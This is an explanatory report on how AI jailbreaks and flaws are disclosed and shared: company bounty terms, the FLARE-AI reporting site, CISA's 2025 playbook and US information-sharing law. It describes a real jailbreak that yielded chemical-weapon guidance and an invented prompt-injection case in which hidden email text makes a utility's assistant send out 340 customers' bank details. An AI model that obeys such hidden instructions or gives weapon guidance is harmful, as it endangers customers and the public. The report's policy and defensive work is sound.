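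In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in a model made by xAI (now SpaceXAI). The company's bounty programme excluded problems with the model itself and gave an email address for them. Barton-Cooper sent screenshots to that address, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the only response was an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without saying so, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know.

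### The NSA's projects with universities

The NSA's university projects described in The Next Wave mostly use AI to help analysts and network defenders. One, with the Georgia Tech Research Institute, concerns threat intelligence, which consists of reports on who is attacking, how and why. Defenders label these reports with entries from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques, to make them easy to search. A label on a forty-page report might show that it describes a fake invoice sent by email, but not on which page, so the NSA wanted labels for individual sentences.

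Daniel Clouse and Leticia Valadez describe the prototype in The Next Wave. The prototype first looks up the catalogue entries that seem relevant to the text. A language model then reads them together with the text and suggests labels, and an analyst accepts or rejects each one. The system stores the accepted labels so that others can search the reports later. ATT&CK has two major revisions a year. Whenever the catalogue changes, the team can give this system the new version, while a conventional classifier would need people to label new examples and retrain it.

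Clouse and Valadez report, from informal observation, that the prototype was more than four times as fast as traditional document classification. They state that nobody had done a rigorous analysis or a study with users, and they publish no accuracy figures. The most useful figures would be precision, the share of suggested labels that are right, and recall, the share of correct labels that the system finds. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the tool saves analysts time or just produces wrong labels faster. The partners planned to add ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which would make the tool more directly useful for AI security.

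The NSA also worked with Johns Hopkins University and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on detecting text written by AI. The team found that ordinary detectors got much worse when the text came from an unfamiliar model or covered a new topic. A network trained only on human writing, to tell authors apart by style, worked better. It largely separated people's writing from that of three language models.

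The NSA's Laboratory for Analytic Sciences hosted the largest of these collaborations by headcount, a 2024 summer conference at North Carolina State University. For eight weeks, 43 researchers from government, companies and universities worked towards a personal daily report for each intelligence analyst, modelled on the president's daily briefing. Three working analysts each visited for a week to advise the project teams.

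The researchers wrote 35 papers for the conference's technical report and gave six prototype demonstrations. Over half of the researchers worked on automatic summaries, and one of their projects aimed to summarise captured network traffic. One study found that people's tiny mouse movements track how hard they are thinking, which could show when a tool is overloading its user. Another found that GPT-4o's summaries were not significantly better than those of models from 2023, though this is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Bo Light, who wrote the account, admits that a cynic might see three summers' work as a move from a defined tool to "a disparate collection of possibilities".

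### Proposals for researchers without a contract

None of these arrangements covers a graduate student who finds a jailbreak at home. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise a proposal by 34 authors to help such people report flaws. They argue that many researchers never report what they find, or tell only one developer, because they fear legal trouble and don't know whom to contact.

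The proposal begins with a standard report that identifies the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the policy it violates. For bad outputs, the report should also state how often they appear, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a prompt gets a forbidden answer in 3% of attempts. An engineer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%.

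The paper also calls for companies to offer a safe harbour, the promise not to sue that CISA and its partners recommend to software vendors. A company's terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and a strict reading of either ban would rule out much ordinary testing. The promise would hold unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken the rules. It binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tests models from several companies needs a promise from each.

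A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help, such as the model's developer, the sites that host it and the firms that build on it. It would set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws, consider requests to extend it and eventually inform the public. CERT/CC does similar work, but the center would define flaws more broadly and send reports to many more recipients.

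Several of the same people then built part of this as FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting AI flaws. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes how they had first argued for legal protection and then tried out their ideas with hundreds of testers at DEF CON, a hackers' convention. To design the site, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and the team found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw.

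A FLARE-AI user first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site stops the report and directs the user to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the user fills in six required fields, or up to 30 for a detailed report. The site turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, which the user can keep or send to dozens of developers, databases and agencies, including CERT/CC through VINCE. The site stores no copy by default, so attackers have less to steal.

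Security researchers tested early versions of the site by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the confusing parts. The team has not yet measured whether the site leads to more reports or faster repairs, and companies can still ignore well-organized reports.

### What companies have adopted

By August 2026, companies had adopted the proposal unevenly. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave compared the main companies' terms for people who report jailbreaks. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

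| Company | How to report a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme, if accepted | Non-disclosure agreement, even for flaws already fixed |
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid | May publish at an agreed time and tell other vendors |
| OpenAI, for weapons of mass destruction | Bounty programme, if accepted | Non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts and findings |
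| Google DeepMind | Feedback button or legal form in the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None stated |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | None stated |

Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to what the 2025 proposal asked for. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute it to pressure after the US government reportedly had access to Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch. If they are right, the company created the programme because it needed to show Washington a credible process, and researchers' arguments alone had achieved less. Safe harbours also remain patchy, because a promise that covers security research may not protect someone testing for jailbreaks if the company has put jailbreaks out of scope.

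In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI published the policy it follows when it reports flaws it finds in other people's software, and gave AI's growing capabilities as a reason for doing so. Outsiders who find jailbreaks in OpenAI's own models get much less freedom under its bounty programme.

Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because repairing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They may both be right, since a quick filter is seldom a permanent fix. That would justify a flexible deadline for a complete repair, but not leaving someone who reports a jailbreak without a human reply, because even a quick partial fix depends on somebody reading the report.

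Barton-Cooper is a frustrated finder and Gleave heads an organisation that does this kind of testing, so both have an interest in the outcome. But they quote the restrictive terms they object to from the companies' own programme rules.

### Publication and secrecy

Academics need to publish, while agencies and companies often need silence. The partners have dealt with this conflict in different ways.

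At the NSA's summer conference, researchers developed their methods on the university campus with unclassified data chosen to resemble what analysts see, such as a public collection of news articles. Some participants with security clearances stayed for a ninth week and tried the methods on existing government systems. Light reports that this worked in every research area, though many of the details are classified. This arrangement lets academics publish, but those without clearance may never learn how well their methods did on the real problem. It suits research on summaries better than research on attacks, where the method itself may be secret.

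CERT/CC instead keeps a finding secret for a limited time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose combining such an embargo with permanent secrecy for the most dangerous details. Researchers would never publish the full prompts or the harmful answers, but they could describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time. A paper could then report that a method had defeated four models but leave out the instructions for using it, although other scientists would find the result harder to check.

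Some people who maintain free software have begun to doubt that embargoes are worth the trouble. One of them, Jeremy Stanley, wrote in April 2026 of being tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and to stop handling it in secret. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that other maintainers receiving similarly large numbers of reports, including those of the Linux kernel, seemed to agree. Their argument is strong for flaws that a volunteer can repair in an afternoon, because secrecy then mostly delays the fix.

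The case for publication is weaker when a jailbreak yields instructions for a chemical weapon. The developer may need weeks to find a reliable defence, and publication would give the method to people who could not have found it themselves. However, research by Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Determined attackers could probably do the same, so a permanent non-disclosure agreement offers less protection than it appears to. It also keeps the finding from other developers whose models may have the same weakness. A short embargo that lets the finder warn those developers, with the exact prompts withheld afterwards, would protect more people.

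## CISA's 2025 playbook for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, released on 14 January 2025, sets out a US government procedure for companies to report attacks on their AI systems. It explains what to report, how to send it and what CISA may do with it. The procedure covers both companies that build AI and companies that only use it, and everything in it is voluntary.

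### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

Reports go to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that works with companies on current threats. CISA announced the JCDC in August 2021, according to its fact sheet *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative*. Members include internet and cloud providers, security firms and the operators of infrastructure such as power grids. The NSA, the FBI, the military's Cyber Command and several other agencies also belong, and the JCDC exchanges warnings with more than 100 foreign cyber defence organisations.

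CISA wants members to send operational staff, such as threat analysts, and refers anyone who wants to discuss policy to other bodies. Members do much of their talking on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some channels are permanent, while others close once members have dealt with a particular problem. Most joint projects involve no more than 20 organisations, which makes it easier for them to trust one another.

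CISA also expects members to contribute information, not just receive it. This resembles the remedy for free-riding of giving warnings only to contributors, but it is weaker because the JCDC also shares much of what it produces with non-members.

### Two rehearsals

JCDC.AI, a group within the JCDC, led the work on the playbook. It first ran two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined emergency. The first took place in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. For four hours, more than 50 experts discussed a cyberattack involving an AI system and how their organisations would share information about it.

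CISA named OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and IBM among the participants, along with AI security firms such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The NSA, the FBI, the Defense and Justice Departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also took part. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, though it ends with "other leading technology firms". CyberScoop reported that 15 companies and several foreign cyber defence agencies attended, but CISA's list doesn't identify any of the foreign agencies.

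Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted the second exercise, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI tested a draft of the playbook. CISA says about 150 specialists from government, industry and foreign partners took part in the two exercises.

According to CISA's web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises were meant to test how companies would respond to an incident that unfolded in several stages, and to find where their response plans fell short. The page includes the scenario of the first exercise but no findings from either exercise, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong or whether the final playbook fixed it.

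### What a company sends

The playbook has a single checklist for incidents and vulnerabilities, with nearly 60 items under nine headings, but CISA accepts incomplete reports. A company reporting an incident describes how and when it noticed the attack, which internet addresses the attacker used, who was affected, what data was lost and what the company has done about it. For a vulnerability, CISA asks for the CVE number if there is one, whether attackers are already using the flaw, and how much access they need. The company should also state how confident it is and whether it saw the evidence itself.

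The checklist's questions about AI are more useful than those on the many forms that collect only a model's name. They cover the model's version, its source, the software around it and the outside systems it could reach. Access to outside systems matters because an assistant that can send email can do more damage than one that only answers questions. The checklist also covers the attacker's prompt and the model's response, but not how often the prompt works, which an engineer needs to know to reproduce the flaw.

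Many of the other items concern signs of ordinary hacking, such as changed file extensions and code shared with known malware. A company whose chatbot has followed a malicious instruction will leave most of these items blank.

Members and non-members can email the report to the JCDC or submit it through CISA's encrypted web form. Those who use the form should also email their JCDC contact. A working attack that isn't yet public should go through CISA's separate vulnerability form, which leads into coordinated disclosure. The instructions are slightly confusing because the checklist for emailed reports also includes the attacker's prompt, and in a prompt injection the prompt is the working attack. The cautious choice is to send the prompt through the vulnerability form and say so in the email.

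The sender also gives the report a Traffic Light Protocol label to show how far CISA may pass it on.

### An invented leak, from first sighting to alert

Suppose an electricity company has an AI assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and replies. An attacker sends it an email containing white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't notice. The text tells the assistant to look up other customers' accounts and email the details to an outside address. On Monday morning, an analyst at the company sees that the assistant has sent 340 messages to the same unknown address.

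For now, only the company's own staff know. They stop the assistant from sending email, save the logs and start on the checklist.

| Heading (shortened) | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Description | Confirmed attack, which our own staff saw |
| Detection | 340 messages to one unknown address, Monday, 2 to 4 a.m. |
| Vulnerabilities | Assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails; no CVE number |
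| Affected AI | Model name and version; maker of the assistant; access to accounts and outgoing email |
| Affected users | 340 customers; names, addresses and bank details |
| Broader impact | No sign that the attacker reached the controls of the power grid |
| Mitigation | Outgoing email switched off |
| Attacker | Unknown |
| Technical data | Hidden text sent separately through the vulnerability form |

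The company leaves out the customers' names, since the checklist calls only for the type and amount of data lost. That afternoon it sends the report with the label amber+strict, which limits access to CISA staff who need the report. CISA says it works with whoever submits information to decide where that information can go. Here, the company agrees that CISA may show the hidden text to the software firm that built the assistant and the AI company that trained the model.

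CISA's analysts now check whether the report is credible and urgent. They compare it with other reports and add what they already know, a step the playbook calls "enrichment". Suppose a water company had reported the same outside address two weeks earlier. CISA asks both victims for permission and opens a small Slack channel for the two victims, the software firm, the AI company and the FBI. Everyone in the channel can see the hidden text and knows who the victims are, but CISA has not yet told other JCDC members about the case.

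By Wednesday, the software firm has changed the assistant so that it can send account details only to the email address on file for the customer. The AI company adds a filter against the hidden text as a partial defence. CISA then drafts an alert that describes the trick, gives the attacker's address and recommends the software firm's restriction. The alert leaves out the victims' names and the exact wording of the hidden text.

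Both victims agree to label the alert green. CISA can now send it to the rest of the JCDC, foreign cyber defence organisations, and information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies in one industry exchange warnings. Recipients may share the alert within their communities but may not post it publicly. Once the software firm's customers have the update, CISA can issue a public version, labelled clear.

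Britain or Australia would hear of the attack only at the alert stage unless the victims had agreed to earlier sharing. That may be enough for their defenders, who can search their records for the attacker's address without knowing which American companies the attacker hit. But with earlier sharing, a government whose own companies used the same assistant could have told them to switch off outgoing email two days sooner.

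### What the playbook leaves out

The playbook doesn't require anyone to act as quickly as they do in the invented case. It imposes no duties on anyone, including CISA, so the electricity company could keep quiet unless some other law required a report, and CISA could leave the report unread for a month. CISA later urged software vendors to acknowledge reports within days, but the playbook sets no such target for the agency. Legal protection is also limited, because the 2015 Act covers AI information only if it counts as a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure".

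The playbook excludes AI safety, which it defines as risks to human life, health, property or the environment. It also excludes fairness and ethics. People who find a safety problem should use their own organisations' procedures. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, which produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, would probably fall outside the playbook, because the danger lies in what the model tells its user and nobody has broken into a computer. The exclusion is understandable because CISA's job is to protect networks, but it leaves out some of the most dangerous flaws an AI model can have.

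Security incidents are also hard to separate from safety incidents. If hidden text makes a hospital's AI assistant recommend the wrong dose of a drug, the hospital faces both a cyberattack and a risk to a patient's health. An AI agent that deletes customer records by mistake may do as much harm as a hacker, but much of the playbook's checklist is about the attacker. The NSA's AI Threats Information Exchange includes accidents in its categories, so in principle it is better suited to such cases.

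### No documented use

No company or agency has publicly described a report made under the playbook or an alert that resulted from one. The procedure may still have been useful in private, because companies prefer to keep attacks quiet and CISA removes names before sharing widely. The programme's director had promised regular updates, but the agency's page on the exercises still described the playbook as forthcoming in September 2025, eight months after its release, which is a small sign of neglect.

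The lack of visible use may have as much to do with companies' incentives as with CISA. Lucas, who works in AI security and was an early supporter of JCDC.AI, wrote in *Thoughts* after one of its exercises. Lucas praised the event but doubted that companies were silent because they lacked a channel, and suspected that they saw more risk than benefit in sharing. A large group may contain a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and Lucas found it hard to define one set of rules for sharing with all of them. An electricity company, for example, might gladly tell a software firm everything but want its rivals to know nothing. Lucas therefore suggested more specific rules on who receives what and which details to remove first.

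Lucas also questioned whether AI incidents need their own procedure, since hospitals, banks and other organisations could adapt the ones they have. The invented leak partly supports this view, because the most reliable fix was an ordinary change to the software around the model. Existing procedures would help less if the only fix were retraining the model.

### Fewer people to receive the reports

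CISA published the playbook six days before President Trump returned to office, and the agency soon began to lose staff. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) reported that nearly 1,000 employees had taken buyouts or deferred resignations since January 2025. By the end of May, nearly all of CISA's senior leaders had resigned or announced that they would.

The JCDC also lost staff that summer. It had few federal employees and relied on contractors from the firm ICF, whose contract expired on 25 July 2025 while a renewal awaited approval. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the number of ICF contractors fell from more than 100 to 10, and CISA could keep those 10 only through two-week extensions until the end of September. The contractors had written memos, arranged meetings and helped maintain relations with other agencies. In a case like the electricity company's, someone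 has to do this work before the victims, the vendors and the FBI can start talking. CISA said it was taking steps to prevent any effect on its operations but declined to say what they were.

CISA lost roughly a third of its workforce between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). By then, it had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. It also did not get initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, when other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to give threat intelligence to. Another source, who used to meet regularly with top officials, told CyberScoop that CISA no longer responded.

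Both sources are anonymous, and Jeff Greene, a former CISA official and one of the named critics in CyberScoop's account, helped found a firm that sells services the agency has scaled back. But their complaints fit the documented loss of staff, and they concern the playbook's first step, which works only if someone at CISA reads the report and replies. The cuts may not explain everything, because Axios noted that some experts had questioned how well CISA protected infrastructure even before the cuts.

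Nick Andersen, the acting director, told employees that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people. *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency promised deeper partnerships while still recovering from the cuts. Earlier that month, however, the White House had left CISA out of a new AI security project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). In November CISA still had an acting chief, whose internal memo on new priorities is the subject of *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026). Companies deciding whether to disclose an attack therefore don't know who will run the agency in a year or how much of its AI work will survive.

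## US legal protection for companies that share, and the forums they share in

A company usually needs its lawyers' approval before it tells CISA or a rival about an attack, and before 2015 the lawyers often refused. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lawyers in almost every industry worried that sharing could bring lawsuits or antitrust claims, and this worry held companies back even where the risk wasn't real. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reassure them.

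Sharing under the Act is voluntary. Companies may share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for cybersecurity purposes, and the Act protects them if they follow its rules. It doesn't cover anything else they share, so their protection depends heavily on how the Act defines those two terms.

### What a company may share

A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system or a weakness in one. The definition covers security vulnerabilities, methods of defeating a security control, ways of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in, and the harm an incident caused, including a description of any stolen data. It also covers any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

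In the invented case of the electricity company's AI assistant, the attacker's address and the hidden text would qualify, but the names of the 340 customers would not. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat.

The U.S. Code (2024) defines a defensive measure as an action, device or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. Both the AI company's filter and the restriction on where the assistant could send account details would count. The definition excludes anything that destroys, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to someone else's system. The electricity company could therefore share the filter with other utilities, but the Act wouldn't protect the company if it shared a program that broke into the attacker's server to delete the stolen data.

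### What the protection consists of

If the electricity company followed the Act when it sent its logs to CISA, a court would have to dismiss a claim by any of the 340 customers over the sharing. The customer could still sue over the leak itself. When a company reports to the federal government, it is generally protected from lawsuits over the sharing only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's channels, which CISA runs. A company that reports directly to the NSA's AI Security Center generally loses this protection but keeps the Act's others. Congress let the president name a second agency to receive reports, but expressly ruled out the Defense Department, including the NSA.

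The Act also includes an exemption from antitrust law, which competitors risk violating when they exchange sensitive information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* lists this exemption among the main provisions. Competitors may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another investigate or stop a threat. They still may not fix prices, organise a boycott or swap customer lists.

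Agencies also can't release a company's report under freedom-of-information law, and the company doesn't lose trade secret protection or legal privilege by sharing it. Regulators can't use the report to take action against the company's lawful activities, although they may draw on it when they write new security rules. An energy regulator that learned of the leak in some other way could investigate as usual.

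The U.S. Code also requires companies that receive a warning to follow any lawful restrictions the sender places on further use or sharing. This probably gives a Traffic Light Protocol label more force than it has by itself, at least when the message contains an indicator.

The Act's list of permitted recipients doesn't include foreign governments. A company that warns British or Australian officials directly can't rely on the Act's protection, even if it sends them exactly what it sent to CISA. Its safest course is to report to CISA and agree that CISA may pass the warning on. Allies therefore depend on CISA to forward warnings, even when the company is willing to contact them itself.

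### Three reports under the Act

An ordinary software flaw is easy to classify. The faulty size check in the image program is a security vulnerability, which the definition names, whether or not a researcher used an AI model to find it. The new version of the program is a defensive measure.

Lawyers are less certain that the Act covers the work surrounding such a report. Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for flaws found with AI, also coordinates scanning and decides which repairs come first. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein advise companies unsure whether the Act fully covers these activities to look for other protection, such as the contract terms for taking part.

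Whether a jailbreak fits the Act's definition depends on what it does. The hidden text that made the electricity company's assistant send out bank details fits well, because it defeated a control that protected customers' data. Barton-Cooper's chemical-weapon jailbreak is much harder to classify. It defeats the model's safeguards, which are technical controls. But the Act is about controls that protect a computer system and the information in it, and here nobody stole data or damaged a computer. The user had permission to use the model and got it to produce dangerous output. A lawyer could argue either side, and might tell the company to describe the method to its rivals only under a contract.

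Copying a model through mass queries is an even harder case. An AI company might see 4,000 accounts, all using the same few proxies, send millions of systematic programming questions, and want to tell a rival which internet addresses to look for. The company can argue that the accounts are extracting confidential information about its model without authorisation, and the definition does cover odd traffic that seems meant to gather technical information for an attack. But each answer went to a paying customer, and the Act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service.

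The exclusion may not apply if the buyers used stolen payment cards or broke into other people's accounts, or if they signed a business contract. Sharing the details the rival most needs also carries legal risk. A list of suspicious accounts resembles a customer list, and an agreement among several companies to refuse service to the same buyer resembles a boycott. IP addresses and descriptions of the query pattern are safer to share than names.

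Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies exchange intelligence. He thinks the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but he told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that it should "absolutely" have new definitions for things like distillation attacks. He favours renewing the current text for a few years while Congress works out the new ones.

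### Expiry and short extensions

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It then lapsed a second time, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), before Congress extended it to 30 September 2026.

Congress acted before that deadline, passing a stopgap spending bill that moved the Act's expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The Act would lapse at the end of that week unless both chambers passed an extension.

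The Act continues to protect whatever companies shared while it was in force, but a lapse leaves new reports unprotected. The electricity company's report would have been protected if sent on 30 September 2025, but not if sent a day later. Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill that would have covered the first gap retroactively, but a lawyer advising a company that October couldn't count on it. Contracts are an imperfect substitute because they can oblige the other party to keep a secret, but they can't bind an antitrust enforcer or stop a customer from suing.

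Few people in the dispute oppose sharing. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal, and a House committee unanimously approved a renewal to 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a multi-year renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts, and he is angry about CISA's past contacts with companies for this purpose. Peters accuses him of confusing the Act with the agency, which has the same initials.

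In November, a coalition of 35 industry groups asked Congress to include a renewal through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The groups, which represent banks, utilities and other infrastructure operators, said AI made renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The prospects for renewal should improve in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to replace Paul as chair.

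### The infrastructure councils, closed and reopened

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2006. For almost twenty years, operators of power grids, pipelines, hospitals and other critical infrastructure met officials through it. American law normally requires outside groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep public records. The department exempted CIPAC from these rules, so a utility could describe a weakness privately.

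Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. The oil and gas industry stopped giving the government the findings of its cyber working group until the department restored legal protection, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute. The 2015 Act also lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, leaving companies with neither CIPAC nor the Act.

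CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on 1 July 2026. It has councils for single sectors, groups of sectors, industries that don't fit any sector, and regions. Under CIPAC, each industry chose its own representatives. CISA's director now approves or removes members, which could bring in useful newcomers but gives companies less say over who hears their confidential information. The meetings are closed, but CISA must post the agendas, according to AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*. The framework runs for two years at a time.

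Industry groups complain that ANCHOR-CI lacks the protection CIPAC gave them, which Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes as protection against antitrust and regulatory exposure. An official told CyberScoop in January 2026 that chief executives had relied on CIPAC as a "liability shield". But FDD writes in its brief that the new councils preserve CIPAC's legal protections.

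FDD is probably right about the law. The Department of Homeland Security's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) exempts the council from the open-meetings rules but grants no immunity from lawsuits, antitrust claims or regulators. Members who shared cyber threat indicators had to mark them as such to get whatever protection other laws provided. As a former CISA official writes in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, the council's records also remained subject to freedom-of-information law, which many people misunderstood. ANCHOR-CI has the same exemption from the open-meetings rules, so companies have regained most of what the charter gave them.

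But they don't all believe it. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had "counted on the legal protections" in CIPAC to speak candidly. If executives spoke candidly because they thought they had immunity, restoring the actual terms won't get them to do so again. CISA could help by publishing a plain explanation of which law protects what in an ANCHOR-CI meeting. It would have to admit that much of the protection comes from the 2015 Act, which Congress has been renewing for a few months at a time.

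Neither framework was designed with AI companies in mind. The former CISA official suggests that one of the cross-sector councils could cover AI threats. Such a council could include both the maker of a model and the utilities and hospitals that use it, which the sector councils seldom did.

### A centre for AI, or the centres that exist

Banks, hospitals, water companies and technology firms already had their own ISACs when the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC in July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, and it would share information about AI threats across all critical infrastructure.

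The centre had made little visible progress by September 2026. The Wiley Rein lawyers listed federal, state and private schemes through which companies could deal with software flaws found by AI, including Gold Eagle and a Californian programme but no AI-ISAC. Because the list was about software flaws, they could have missed a small body that worked only on attacks against models. But they would probably have included a national centre that companies could join.

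The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, has argued that the existing centres are enough. Its case is good when the weakness is in the software around a model, as in the electricity company's leak. An energy ISAC could have warned other utilities about the leak without a new institution. Members of an existing centre also already know one another. FDD's brief raises a similar concern that the new infrastructure councils could mean duplicate meetings for companies with few security staff.

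The case is weaker for flaws in the models themselves. A hospital that hears of a new universal jailbreak can do little but switch the model off or wait. The people who can respond work at a few developers, and they need the exact prompts, which nobody should send to hundreds of hospitals. An AI-ISAC open to all infrastructure companies would have the same problem unless it had a small group just for developers.

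### The developers' own agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, already has a group of that kind. In March 2025 it announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Each member can change its own models, so it can act on a warning.

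The agreement resembles the contributors-only club in the invented example of the four AI companies. Sharing cost each company $3 million and each warning it received was worth $2 million, so joining was worthwhile only if at least two others contributed. If half that cost was legal risk and the 2015 Act removed it, sharing would cost $1.5 million and one other contributor would be enough. But without the club's rule, each company would still be $1.5 million better off not sharing, because it would receive the others' warnings anyway. Legal protection therefore makes such a club much easier to start, but the companies still need its rule to make sharing worthwhile.

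The Forum's weakness is its limited membership. xAI didn't sign the agreement, so the agreement didn't require it to tell the signatories about the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI that October. Academics, allied governments and smaller developers are also outside the Forum. It is also unclear how much the members share, since Longpre and colleagues saw little sign of competitors passing reports to each other.

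The Act's uncertain definitions also affect the members, who compete directly with one another. The topics they most want to discuss include jailbreaks that yield dangerous advice and foreign firms that copy their models, and it is unclear whether the antitrust exemption covers either.

### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026, days after meeting the heads of the largest American AI companies, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among the members. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the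 government's responsibility for them.

Geller reported that Trump also wants the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. CISA already does some of this work through the JCDC and ANCHOR-CI, but it has no visible part in the task force. The Act usually protects companies from lawsuits only when they share information through the Homeland Security channel, so a company that takes evidence of an attack straight to the task force may not be protected. It would also be giving that evidence to a group led in part by an antitrust enforcer. A cautious company would send the evidence to CISA first and ask CISA to pass it on.

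### Whether protection leads to sharing

The best figures on sharing come from Automated Indicator Sharing, the free service that CISA built to carry out the 2015 Act. Participants' computers automatically send one another indicators such as malicious internet addresses. In 2024 the Homeland Security inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor stopped sending them. The Act's protections were in force and unchanged throughout, so legal protection wasn't enough to keep companies and agencies sharing. A service that relies on a few large contributors can also shrink quickly.

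However, the number of indicators is a crude measure of value, since a million outdated addresses may be worth less than one clear account of how hidden text took over an AI assistant. The service suits addresses and file signatures, which a firewall can block automatically. A jailbreak is hard to reduce to a signature, so even a busy exchange of this kind would help AI developers only a little.

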